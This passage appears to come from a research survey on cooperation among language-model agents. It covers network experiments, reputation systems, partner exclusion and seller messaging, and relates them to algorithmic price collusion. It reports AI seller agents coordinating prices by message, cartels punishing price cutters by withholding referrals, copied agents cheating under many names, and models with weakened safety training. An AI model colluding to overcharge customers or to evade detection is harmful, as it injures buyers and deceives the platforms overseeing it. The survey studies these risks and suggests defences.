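A shared software supplier could reverse the effect of density. If each seller copied its most profitable rival, a dense market would push sellers toward lower prices. But if one supplier set the pricing rule for all of them and tuned it to raise their average profit, they would all charge the high price without needing to imitate, retaliate or even know who their rivals were.

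## Experiments with language-model agents on fixed networks

Theories of how grids, hubs and numbers of neighbours affect cooperation mostly assume that agents imitate one another, so their predictions may not hold for language-model agents. Experiments so far suggest that the shape of a fixed network modestly affects how much these agents cooperate. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt usually matter more.

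### People on a grid and on a network with hubs

The most useful benchmark is an experiment with 1,229 people, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012). The players were split between two networks, a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each and a network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Every round, each player chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector.

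Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, along nearly identical paths, although theory predicted plenty of it. Under the general version of the benefit-to-cost rule, these payoffs are equivalent to a ratio of about 5.7, which is higher than the grid's four neighbours per agent. Simulations of imitators suggested that hubs would help even more.

The players could see their neighbours' earnings, but these had no visible effect on their choices, so they didn't seem to be copying successful neighbours. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected responded much less to their neighbours and, if anything, took advantage of cooperative ones. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, modelled a population that included such players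 and found that the network made no difference.

A simplified example shows how network structure can make no difference to the overall cooperation rate. Suppose each agent's chance of cooperating rises linearly from 20% if none of its neighbours just cooperated to 60% if all of them did. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, the average share of cooperating neighbours equals the overall cooperation rate, $x$. The rate therefore settles where $x=0.2+0.4x$, at one third, whether the links form tight clusters or connect agents at random. The network can matter if the response isn't linear, if it also depends on the agent's own last move, or if some agents have more neighbours than others.

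### The same networks with language models

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* repeated the experiment with a version of Meta's Llama 4 in place of every person. Like the original, it included a second treatment in which each player had new, randomly chosen neighbours every round. The table shows the share of choices that were cooperative.

| | People, fixed links | People, reshuffled links | Llama 4, fixed links | Llama 4, reshuffled links |
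|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.368 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Network with hubs | 0.405 | 0.322 | 0.314 | 0.361 |

With fixed links, cooperation was slightly higher on the network with hubs than on the grid, by 0.037 among people and 0.023 among models. People on both networks and models on the grid cooperated more when links were fixed than when they were reshuffled, but models on the network with hubs cooperated less.

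The two human comparisons are weak evidence that fixed links help cooperation. The same people played both treatments, and cooperation was already low when the reshuffled rounds began. The averages for fixed links include the early rounds, when cooperation was still falling from 60%. It then settled near 30%, about the same as the reshuffled average.

Experience can't explain the differences among the models in the same way, because each agent saw only the previous round. But the study ran most conditions only once, apparently including the reshuffled ones, so the reversal on the network with hubs may be either a real effect of fixed links on these agents or chance.

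The study tested nine models on the grid and chose this one because its average was closest to the human data, so the similarity between the human and model averages is not independent evidence that the model behaves like a person. The prompt also told the agents that their neighbours were humans, which substantially changed their behaviour. Agents that know they are dealing with other software might act differently.

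The model agents on the grid also differed from one another much less than people did. Individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.069 among models, compared with 0.170 among people. If every agent had cooperated with a 29% probability each round, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.064 over the 51 rounds. The agents repeated their previous choice 58% of the time, close to the 59% expected from independent choices with a 29% probability of cooperation. They did respond to their neighbours, but hardly any agent cooperated persistently, so clusters of cooperators would have had difficulty surviving.

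On the network with hubs, the spread among model agents was 0.148, far more than chance would produce. These agents used the same model and instructions, apart from their number of neighbours, so the extra variation probably came from their positions in the network. Position can therefore affect what individual agents do even if the average barely changes. Among people, the number of neighbours had no clear effect.

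### Fifty agents with assigned personalities

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) found larger differences between networks. Fifty agents, all running on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent's prompt described one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types.

Each agent chose whether to cooperate with each neighbour separately, unlike the people in the earlier experiment. Before choosing, it saw its past rounds with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and the share of all its neighbours that had cooperated in the last round.

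The agents had an average of about four links each on all four networks. In the regular network, every agent had exactly four. The two small-world networks started as a ring in which each agent was linked to the two nearest agents on either side, and then 10% of the links in one network and 50% in the other were redirected at random. The fourth network was scale-free, with a few hubs that had many more links than the other agents. Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs.

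| Network | Clustering | Average path length | Links where both agents cooperated | Individual choices to cooperate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.090 | 3.04 | 0.478 | 67% |
| Small-world, 10% redirected | 0.343 | 3.64 | 0.456 | 65% |
| Small-world, 50% redirected | 0.138 | 2.97 | 0.367 | 58% |
| Scale-free | 0.261 | 2.50 | 0.420 | 61% |

The study's "cooperation rate" counts only links where both agents cooperated, so it isn't comparable with the rates for people and Llama 4 above. The share of individual choices that were cooperative can be calculated from the payoffs. If both agents cooperate on a share $x$ of links, one does on a share $y$ and neither does on a share $z$, the average payoff per agent per link is $3x+2.5y+z$. This average was 2.54 on the regular network, which gives $y=0.39$, so agents cooperated in $x+y/2$, or 67%, of their choices.

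### Clusters and shortcuts

Qiu explains the ranking by saying that tight local clusters protect cooperation, while shortcuts across the network let defectors exploit distant groups. The two small-world networks fit this explanation, since the one with more redirected links had less clustering, shorter paths and less cooperation.

The regular network doesn't fit this pattern, because it had the most cooperation but the least clustering, and its paths were shorter than those in the first small-world network. A ring of 50 agents with no redirected links would have a clustering of 0.5 and an average path length of 6.6. The regular network's figures look more like those of a network in which each agent is linked to four random others, which would mean it also had many shortcuts.

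Uneven numbers of neighbours are another possible explanation. Every agent in the regular network had the same number of neighbours. Redirecting links made the numbers uneven, and they were more uneven still in the scale-free network. Qiu repeated the experiment with two other random seeds, which change the links and the placement of personalities, and with populations of 100 and 300. In all four repetitions, as this explanation predicts, cooperation was highest on the regular network, followed by the first small-world network, the second and the scale-free one.

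The evidence is still mixed. In the original run, the scale-free network did better than the second small-world network. With a different model, Gemma 3, the scale-free network did best, at 0.182 compared with 0.143 for the regular network.

A better test would give every agent the same number of neighbours and change only how the links are arranged. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) uses eight networks that would suit this test. Each has 16 agents with three neighbours apiece, but their average path lengths differ. The agents search a map for high payoffs and don't face a social dilemma, so testing whether shortcuts reduce cooperation would require a different game.

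Some of the gaps between networks are also small compared with the noise. On the regular network, the three seeds gave 0.478, 0.646 and 0.521, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst networks for any one seed. The study also reports results for the scale-free network with randomly assigned personalities from two separate experiments. The three seeds gave 0.420, 0.545 and 0.455 in one and 0.438, 0.565 and 0.492 in the other, so what appear to be repetitions of the same condition can differ by 0.02 to 0.04. The regular network beat the first small-world network by only 0.01 to 0.02 in the three runs with 50 agents.

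The consistent order is still some evidence of a difference between the networks. The regular network ranked above the first small-world network, which ranked above the second, for every seed, population size and model. The same order appeared in the Stag Hunt and the snowdrift game, although some of these runs may have shared the same links and personalities.

In the snowdrift game, both agents cooperated on 56.8% of the links in the regular network, 48.0% and 44.0% in the small-world networks, and 50.3% in the scale-free network. Qiu didn't include a population where everyone meets everyone, so these results don't contradict the finding that a grid can reduce cooperation among imitators in this game.

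The experiment also provides little evidence about how the number of neighbours affects cooperation, because every network averaged about four. It does allow a rough check on density, because going from 50 to 300 agents with four links each cut the density of the regular network from about 0.08 to 0.013. The cooperation rate was 0.55 with 300 agents, the same as the average of the three runs with 50. For these agents, density seems to have little effect on cooperation if each agent's number of neighbours stays the same.

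### What the agents responded to

When Qiu stopped telling agents how many neighbours had cooperated, the cooperation rate, which had ranged from 0.37 to 0.48 across the four networks, fell to about 0.24 on all of them, and the differences between networks disappeared. By the calculation above, the share of individual choices that were cooperative on the regular network fell from 67% to 43%.

This result is expected, because an agent that chooses separately for each neighbour and knows nothing about the others is playing several unrelated two-player games. The network still determines who plays whom, but one game can't influence another. In this experiment, the network therefore affected behaviour through one piece of text in the prompt. An operator that removed that text would eliminate most of the network's effect, but in this case would also lose a lot of harmless cooperation.

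The wording of that text may have added to the effect, because it stated which action most neighbours had chosen as well as giving a percentage. An agent that follows the majority could change its choice when the share of cooperating neighbours rises from 45% to 55%, but might not when it rises from 60% to 90%. The arrangement of links can then affect average cooperation, because it determines which agents see a cooperative majority. The study didn't compare prompts with and without the majority statement.

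Seeing past rounds with a partner mattered much less. Pairs of agents cooperated in 49% of choices whether or not they could see their history. This suggests that retaliation did little to sustain cooperation, although the unchanged average could hide changes in individual behaviour. Qiu removed the history only in two-player games, so it could still matter more on a network.

The assigned personalities made an even larger difference. In two-player games, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time and those with "thinking" personalities 22%. Agents with no personality, playing partners whose type they couldn't see, cooperated only 7% of the time. Without the personality prompts, the agents might have cooperated too little for any network to have an effect.

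### Changing the hubs

Qiu also changed the personalities of the five agents with the most links on the scale-free network. Both agents cooperated on 67.5% of all links when these hubs had a sociable, feeling personality (ESFJ), 28.0% when they had a commanding, thinking one (ENTJ), and 43.8% when personalities were assigned randomly. Qiu calls the hubs' influence "hub determinism".

Part of the drop in mutual cooperation comes directly from the hubs' own links. In a large network of this type, about half of all links involve at least one of the 10% of agents with the most links. If ENTJ hubs never cooperated and no other agents changed their behaviour, mutual cooperation would disappear from those links, and the overall rate would fall from 0.438 to about 0.22. The observed drop to 0.280 could therefore have happened without the hubs influencing any other agents.

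The gain from ESFJ hubs is harder to explain this way. If the hubs always cooperated and their neighbours kept cooperating at the usual 61%, the rate would be about 0.52. The actual rate was 0.675, so the hubs probably made other agents more cooperative, perhaps by raising the share of cooperators that their neighbours saw. But the gain varied between seeds. In another run, the rate rose only from 0.492 to 0.548, which the hubs' own choices could explain.

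The prompt told ESFJ agents that they value harmony and cooperation. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an operator gives cooperative instructions to the best-connected agents. It doesn't show that being a hub makes an agent cooperative. A useful comparison would be to give the same instructions to five agents with few links.

ENTJ hubs had a weaker effect in a larger network. With 300 agents, ENTJ hubs lowered the rate from 0.462 to 0.388, and ESFJ hubs raised it to 0.615.

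Targeting hubs also helped in a different kind of simulation. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), a language model helped design campaigns that pushed 80 agents on a scale-free network to cooperate. With no restrictions, the system aimed all ten campaigns at hubs, and the cooperation rate reached 0.873. The rate was 0.770 when rules barred fear and misleading claims and limited how strongly the campaigns affected agents. But the agents followed a fixed equation in which exposure to a campaign always made cooperation more likely, so the result is weak evidence about whether language-model agents would respond to such pressure.

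### The model matters more than the network

Two experiments let us compare the effects of the model and the network. Qiu repeated the network runs with small versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The cooperation rates again count only links where both agents cooperated. Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, tested four small models on three starting networks. Groups of eight agents played a game in which each could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. Agents could change their links during the game, so the experiment compares only starting networks.

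| Experiment | Cooperation across models on one network | Cooperation across networks for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu | 0.06 to 0.48 (regular) | Llama 3.2: 0.37 to 0.48; Gemma 3: 0.13 to 0.18; Qwen 2.5: 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Fardnia and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.00 (small-world) | Mistral: always 1.00; Llama 3: 0.86 to 1.00; Phi-3: 0.32 to 0.43; Gemma 3: 0.19 to 0.76 |

In both experiments, cooperation generally varied more between models than between networks. The exception was Gemma 3 in the second experiment, whose cooperation varied almost as much between networks as cooperation varied between models. Mistral always cooperated, whatever the starting network. Network structure is most likely to matter for models whose choices depend on what others do.

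The wide differences between models on the same grid in the Llama 4 study also suggest that the choice of model matters more than the network. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model cooperated the most, and versions of Llama 3.1 "abliterated" to weaken the effects of safety training behaved differently from the originals. By comparison, moving Llama 4 from the grid to the network with hubs changed its average by only 0.023. The study didn't run all nine models on both networks, so some of the others may be more sensitive to the network.

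The results of the two experiments in the table seem to conflict on whether random links reduce cooperation. Qiu found less cooperation as links became more random. Fardnia and colleagues found the most cooperation on the random network for two of their four models. They attribute this to the network's random structure, but their networks also differed in the number of neighbours each agent had. In groups that mixed the four models, agents started with an average of about 2.5 neighbours on the random network, 3.5 on the scale-free one and 6.25 on the small-world one, out of a possible seven.

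Assuming that groups with only one model had similar starting networks, both Gemma 3 and Phi-3 cooperated more when they began with fewer neighbours. Gemma 3's cooperation rates were 0.76, 0.47 and 0.19, from fewest starting neighbours to most. The cause may therefore be the number of neighbours rather than the network's randomness. This would fit the general prediction that more neighbours make cooperation harder. In imitation theory, however, a benefit only twice the cost is too small to favour cooperation on any of these networks. Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern, cooperating least on the random network.

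On average, the prompt affected cooperation more than the network did. Fardnia and colleagues report cooperation rates of 0.65 with a neutral prompt, 0.89 when the prompt told agents to maximise their own wealth and 0.93 when it told them to maximise society's. In the mixed groups, the overall rate ranged only from 0.66 to 0.76 across the three networks. Telling agents to pursue their own wealth made them more cooperative, even though an agent in a single round always earns more by keeping its money. The agents may have expected others to reciprocate, or the small models may have misunderstood the incentives.

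### From harmless cooperation to collusion

Mutual cooperation in these games harms nobody outside the group. A model might behave differently if cooperating meant overcharging customers or hiding mistakes from an operator, because its training or instructions may discourage that. Keppo and colleagues' pricing agents, for example, cut their prices sharply when told not to collude. On a network, the same instruction could make every agent defect from the cartel, which would weaken the network's effect. The effect could instead be stronger if some agents complied and others waited to see what their neighbours did.

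Researchers could test this by running the same game, with the same networks and payoffs to the agents, under two descriptions. One would present cooperation as helping with a neighbour's work, and the other would present it as keeping prices high at customers' expense. The test would need several models, including stronger ones than those used here, because a network that has no effect on one model may have a large effect on another.

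## Changing partners, reputation and the choice of whom to deal with

On a large platform, an agent may act every few minutes and still rarely meet the same partner twice. A cheated partner then has little chance to retaliate, so cooperation depends on how other agents react. They can punish cheating without knowing who started it, check an agent's record before dealing with it, or refuse to deal with it.

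### Punishment by strangers

Suppose a platform pairs its $N$ agents at random each round to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If only the cheated partner retaliates, an agent that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 each time it meets that partner again. The two meet in any given round with probability $1/(N-1)$, so deterring cheating requires a discount factor of at least $1-1/N$, which is 0.99 with 100 agents.

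Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that a community can sustain cooperation even if its agents can't recognise each other. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone it meets. Its new partners do the same, and the defection eventually reaches the agent that started it. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) shows that this "contagious" punishment can work without agents being excessively patient.

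Each defector meets one agent per round, so the number of defectors can at most double. At first it nearly does, because almost everyone they meet is still cooperating. Later, defectors increasingly meet each other. If there are $k$ defectors now, the expected number next round is

$$k+k\,\frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

Starting from one defector among 100 agents, this gives roughly 2, 4, 8, 15, 28, 49, 74 and 93 over the first eight rounds, and almost all 100 after the ninth. At one meeting every ten minutes, nine rounds take an hour and a half. With 1,000 agents, it takes about four more rounds.

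The original cheat earns 5 from every cooperator it meets in the meantime. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, calculate $\phi$, the share of the cheat's meetings that will be with cooperators, giving later meetings less weight. With these payoffs the cheat averages $1+4\phi$, so it gains nothing by cheating if $\phi$ is at most 0.5. The table shows the discount factor at which $\phi$ falls to that level.

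| Agents | Only the cheated partner retaliates | Defection spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.93 |

A larger population makes cooperation harder in both cases, but much less so when defection spreads. If agents can also see what some other pairs did, defection spreads faster, and Camera and Gioffré prove that cooperation then requires less patience.

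A cheated agent also needs a reason to pass the punishment on. At the thresholds in the table it has one, because defecting raises its immediate payoff and one more defector makes little difference once defection is spreading. A much more patient agent might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread. Ellison's solution, as Camera and Gioffré describe it, is to have everyone return to cooperation when a random public signal takes certain values. This makes the punishment milder, so agents have less reason to avoid triggering it.

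### One faulty agent

Contagion punishes innocent agents, and a single accidental defection can trigger it. If 100 agents each defect by accident 1% of the time, the first accident comes within two rounds on average. A public signal to start cooperating again can repair the damage from isolated accidents, but not from an agent that always defects, because that agent restarts the contagion after every reset. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's tests, so it would have nearly the same effect.

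Larger groups are more likely to contain a bad agent. If each agent has a 1% chance of being bad, a group of ten includes at least one bad agent about 10% of the time, and a group of 100 does about 63% of the time. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, show that when the gains from trade grow in proportion to the group, the best group size is on the order of one divided by the chance that an agent is bad, or about 100 agents here. Splitting a platform into smaller groups can therefore protect cooperation, even among very patient agents.

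Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no punishment rule can sustain cooperation in an anonymous group as it grows if the number of faulty agents, which always defect, is sufficiently uncertain. An agent that pretends to be faulty looks the same as one that is, so the others can't punish it without also reacting to ordinary variation in the number of faulty agents. If each agent has a 1% chance of being faulty, their bound implies that the others can achieve at most 16% of the gains from full cooperation in a group of 10,000, and at most 1.6% in a group of a million.

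Recognisable identities help deter cheating, but agents also need to learn who has cheated others. Suppose a population grows from 100 to 10,000 agents. If agents punish only those that cheated them personally, the expected length of the game has to grow about 100-fold to keep deterring cheats. If they also learn about cheats by watching how their own partners behave, it still has to grow at least tenfold. If partners exchange blacklists before they play, it only has to roughly double.

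In Sugaya and Wolitzky's blacklist scheme, agents share the names of those they believe have defected against a rational agent, and defect only against agents on the list. The scheme is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no rational agent can gain much by departing from it. This might not hold in a real marketplace, where a seller may gain a lot by falsely accusing a competitor.

### What a reputation has to record

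A public record can replace gossip. But if the record only counts defections, an agent that defects to punish a known cheat gets the same mark as the cheat, which damages its reputation.

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models agents who meet new partners each round and see a few of each partner's past actions. A small share of agents follow fixed habits instead of seeking the highest payoff. With the usual payoffs, always defecting is then the only equilibrium. Defecting instead of cooperating gains an agent 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, but does the same damage to its reputation in both cases. Agents therefore have more reason to defect against partners with good records than against those with bad ones, which rewards a bad record.

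The result reverses if cooperating with a defector hurts the cooperator enough. Suppose a lone cooperator loses 2 instead of getting 0. Defecting then earns 3 more than cooperating against a defector, but still only 2 more against a cooperator. In this case, cooperation can survive if agents see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and always defect if they see two or more.

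A more detailed record doesn't necessarily help. Heller and Mohlin consider one record that shows only that a deal went wrong, not who cheated, and another that shows what both sides did. Either can sustain cooperation only if the cheater gains less than half of what the victim loses. With the usual payoffs, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 3, so neither record works.

Agents can sustain cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma if each agent's record shows only how it treated partners that cooperated. They can then punish a cheat by defecting without damaging their own records. A platform that lowers both sides' ratings whenever a deal fails would do worse, because it would penalise victims and agents that punish cheats as well as the cheats.

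### New accounts and copied agents

A record is useful only if a cheat can't easily escape it. If new accounts are free and other agents trust newcomers, a cheat can earn 5 every round by opening a new account each time.

Established agents could respond by putting every newcomer on probation, defecting against it for its first few rounds. An agent that cheats and then opens a new account would earn 2 less in each of those rounds than one that kept its good reputation. The calculation is the same as for forgiving punishments between fixed partners, so two rounds of probation deter cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.62. But honest newcomers lose the same amount. If an operator creates a new agent for every task and each agent lasts ten rounds, the operator loses a fifth of the gains from cooperation to two rounds of probation.

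A refundable deposit avoids this waste if someone can verify cheating. An agent that would gain 2 by cheating but lose a deposit worth more than 2 has no reason to cheat, even if it plans to disappear afterwards.

An operator that runs 50 copies of a cheating agent under 50 names could cheat 50 partners before any copy has a bad record. Separate names would also let the copies give each other good ratings. Since copies tend to behave alike, a platform could pool their records and warn other partners after the first few cases of cheating.

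An agent's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Affonso found that a model's successor may cooperate far less, and a seller that switched to such a successor would keep a reputation the new model hadn't earned. Platforms therefore need to know when an agent's model or instructions change, as well as who owns the account.

### Reputation among language-model agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language models could build cooperation through reputation alone. Groups of 12 agents played a donation game for 12 rounds, and no pair met twice. Each agent started with 10 units. In each round, half the agents chose how much to give a partner, who received twice that amount.

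Before giving, each agent saw what share of resources its partner had last given away, what share the recipient of that gift had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. This let the agent distinguish a selfish partner from one that had refused to help someone selfish. The richest half of the agents survived each game, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations.

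Among the three models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average over the generations. GPT-4o became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting change. Cooperation grew in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. A small difference at the start may determine whether cooperation grows, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

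The study measured success by final wealth, which exaggerates differences in generosity because the gains compound. Agents would finish with an average of about 394 units if they all gave 50% each time, and about 931 if they all gave 60%.

The information about partners seems to have mattered. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain from three steps to one, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and didn't grow at all among Gemini agents. But reputation may not explain all the growth. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, which would raise donations even if nobody rewarded generosity. Testing new agents against a fixed group would separate the two effects, but the study didn't do this.

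Letting agents punish their partners also had mixed results. Agents could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of a partner's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and became richer on average, while Gemini agents did it in 14% and became much poorer. Punishment could therefore support cooperation among agents running one model and cause damaging conflict among agents running another.

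The gossip experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* suggests that more recent models also respond to reputation. But the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated much less when their partners varied, and reputation would have to make up for that drop.

### Fixed and shuffled partners

Smaller models may not detect that their partners are changing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five such models with people from a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. People cooperated in 56.1% of choices with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled each round.

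Most of the models showed no such drop over 100 rounds. Qwen 2.5 always cooperated in both conditions, Falcon stayed above 87%, and Gemma fell only from 93% to 88%. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%. In the earlier result, Llama 4 also cooperated slightly more with reshuffled neighbours on the network with hubs.

However, the opponent's memory also differed between the two conditions. With a fixed partner, both agents remembered past rounds, but in the shuffled condition the agent being measured faced an opponent with no memory. The scores show how often opponents cooperated, because an agent earned 3 points whenever its opponent cooperated and 1 more whenever it defected itself. Phi earned 177 points with a fixed partner and 248 with shuffled ones, so its opponents must have cooperated 35% and 66% of the time, respectively. Phi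 may simply have been responding to more cooperative opponents. Gemma's opponents cooperated slightly less in the shuffled condition, 86% of the time compared with 94%, and Gemma also cooperated less.

Qwen's results are also hard to interpret. It earned 300 points, the most available from mutual cooperation, so its opponents never defected and it never had to decide whether to retaliate. The models were small and mostly old, and Gao and Raffo ran no statistical tests. Their results are a reason not to use such models as stand-ins for people, but they are weak evidence about current commercial agents.

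### Cooperation within competing teams

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested a theory that people cooperate most when they meet repeatedly and their groups compete. Six copies of a model played matches lasting several rounds. In the first condition, each agent played all the others and tried to maximise its own score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. In the third, agents played both teammates and rivals, and were told to seek high scores for both themselves and their team. Each condition had five runs per model.

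| Model | Everyone meets, no teams | Only rival teams meet | Everyone meets, two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito 14B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The table shows the share of choices that were cooperative. Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates. Cogito cooperated most when it met only rivals. It also did worse than the other two on questions that Tonini and Galke asked after each match to test understanding of the game.

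The change in instructions could explain much of this. Two teammates earn 6 points for their team if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent trying to raise its team's score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, even with no rival team. A better test would keep the instructions the same and change only whether a rival team exists.

In the first round of a match, when agents didn't know whom they were facing, Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the combined condition than in the condition without teams. Cooperation rose from 0.27 to 0.39 for Qwen3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Phi-4. Two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so this isn't quite cooperation with a stranger.

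### Choosing and dropping partners

Agents that can choose their partners don't have to defect to punish a cheat. They can leave. How much this hurts depends on how soon the cheat finds someone else. If it finds a new victim at once, it earns 5 in every round. If it waits $m$ rounds while earning 1 per round, it averages

$$\frac{5+m}{1+m}$$

The agent has to wait more than one round for this to be less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating. A platform that finds new partners within seconds therefore makes it easier for victims to leave, but also makes their leaving a weaker punishment.

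The threat of leaving a partner who cheats can deter cheating more effectively when some agents always defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 1996 model of this by Ghosh and Ray. The other agents in the model are reluctant to cheat a good partner because they would have to return to a pool where the next partner might be bad.

In a 2011 experiment, David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis found that cooperation among people depends on how often they can change partners. Players could pay to benefit all their neighbours, and each round some pairs could form or cut a link after one player saw how the other had behaved. Cooperation remained stable when 30% of pairs had this chance, but declined when only 10% did, when links were fixed, or when the experimenters reshuffled links at random. People tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators, so defectors lost future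 benefits.

*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* reports a similar result from simulations of agents that imitate each other. Cooperators do well if agents can change partners quickly enough relative to how often they change strategies. Faster play could therefore undermine partner choice if the platform doesn't also let agents update their links more often.

It is harder to say whether language-model agents would use this power well. Tonini and Galke let their agents end a match early, but didn't compare this with a version in which they had to stay. Fardnia and colleagues let their agents change their links, but compared different starting networks rather than fixed and changeable links. A controlled test would give half of the groups the power to cut links and keep the model, payoffs and number of partners the same across all groups. The number of partners needs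 to be controlled because agents that cut links also end up with fewer partners.

### Exclusion as a cartel's weapon

Exclusion works best where agents can see each other's behaviour. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* describes the threat of exclusion as a powerful support for cooperation in small groups that can observe their members accurately. A cartel of a few sellers with posted prices is such a group.

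Suppose the kettle sellers refer customers to each other when they run out of stock. In the standard two-seller market, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price raises its profit per round from 0.337 to 0.412 until its rival responds. If referrals are worth clearly more than that 0.075 gain per round to a patient seller, the threat of losing them is enough to stop it from cutting its price, and its rival doesn't need to start a price war.

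The usual test for collusion, a forced price cut, could miss this because the punishment would appear in referral records rather than prices. Customers would also not get the temporarily lower prices that a price war brings.

Anonymity can protect customers from collusion. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a market where firms choose how much to produce and some may always produce the same amount. If the number of such firms is uncertain enough, industry profits fall toward zero as the total number of firms grows, however patient the firms are. Named accounts and reliable records could remove this protection by letting a cartel target the seller that broke the agreement.

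But being able to identify agents by name may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) show in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* that a large group can't sustain voluntary contributions to a shared good if some members never contribute, even when it can reward those who do. By analogy, a large cartel may need to penalise sellers that undercut it as well as reward loyal members.

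A platform can limit this power by restricting the reasons for which agents may exclude each other. It could let agents refuse partners that failed to deliver or pay, but forbid sellers to withdraw referrals or supplies from another seller because it cut its prices. To enforce this rule, the platform would need to check whether sellers lose partners soon after they cut prices, since an agent can easily give another reason for ending a deal.

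## Communication links, private channels and hubs

Agents that observe each other's actions can retaliate against a price cut or refuse a partner with a bad record without exchanging messages. Messages let them agree on a plan before anyone acts, divide work, persuade each other and spread false claims. The effect of messages depends on who can read them and on who controls something the others need.

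### What messages add to observed actions

Suppose kettle sellers A and B charge the competitive price, but both would prefer the monopoly price. Without messages, A can suggest the higher price only by raising its own and waiting for B to follow. In the standard two-seller market, this cuts A's profit per round from 0.223 to 0.118 until B follows. If the sellers can exchange messages, A can propose at no cost that both raise their prices at noon.

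The message doesn't bind B, which could still gain by undercutting A at noon. Messages help agents choose one of the many agreements that repeated contact can support, but the agents still need a threat to enforce it. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, chat mattered much more than the frequency of interaction.

Messages are also useful when agents need to do different things. If six agents each pick one of six tasks at random, they avoid duplicates only 1.5% of the time. If they announce their choices in turn, they can avoid duplicates every time. Sellers that want to divide customers among themselves face the same problem and can solve it the same way.

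Finally, a message can change what an agent believes about something it can't observe, such as another agent's calendar or costs. This makes honest coordination easier but also makes lying possible.

### Messages between sellers

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested how sellers behave when they can talk to each other. Five language-model sellers and five language-model buyers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Every round, the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the price of each trade at the average of the two.

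In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in another ten, sellers couldn't send messages. The prompt didn't suggest using messages to collude. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Total profit | $451 (381 to 521) | $613 (385 to 919) |
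| Trades per session (estimated) | 43 | 79 |

Sellers that could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices moved closer together over time. Their private reasoning, as graded by a language model, also contained more attempts to coordinate. But the intervals for trade prices with and without messages overlap, and average profit was lower with messages.

The likely reason is that buyers refused many of the higher prices. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade gives roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. These are estimates because the average price doesn't weight rounds by their number of trades. Each missed trade wasted $20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared. Messages therefore seem to have increased collusion among the sellers and conflict between sellers and buyers. The sellers who exchanged messages did better toward the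 end of the sessions, so collusion might have raised their profits in a longer game.

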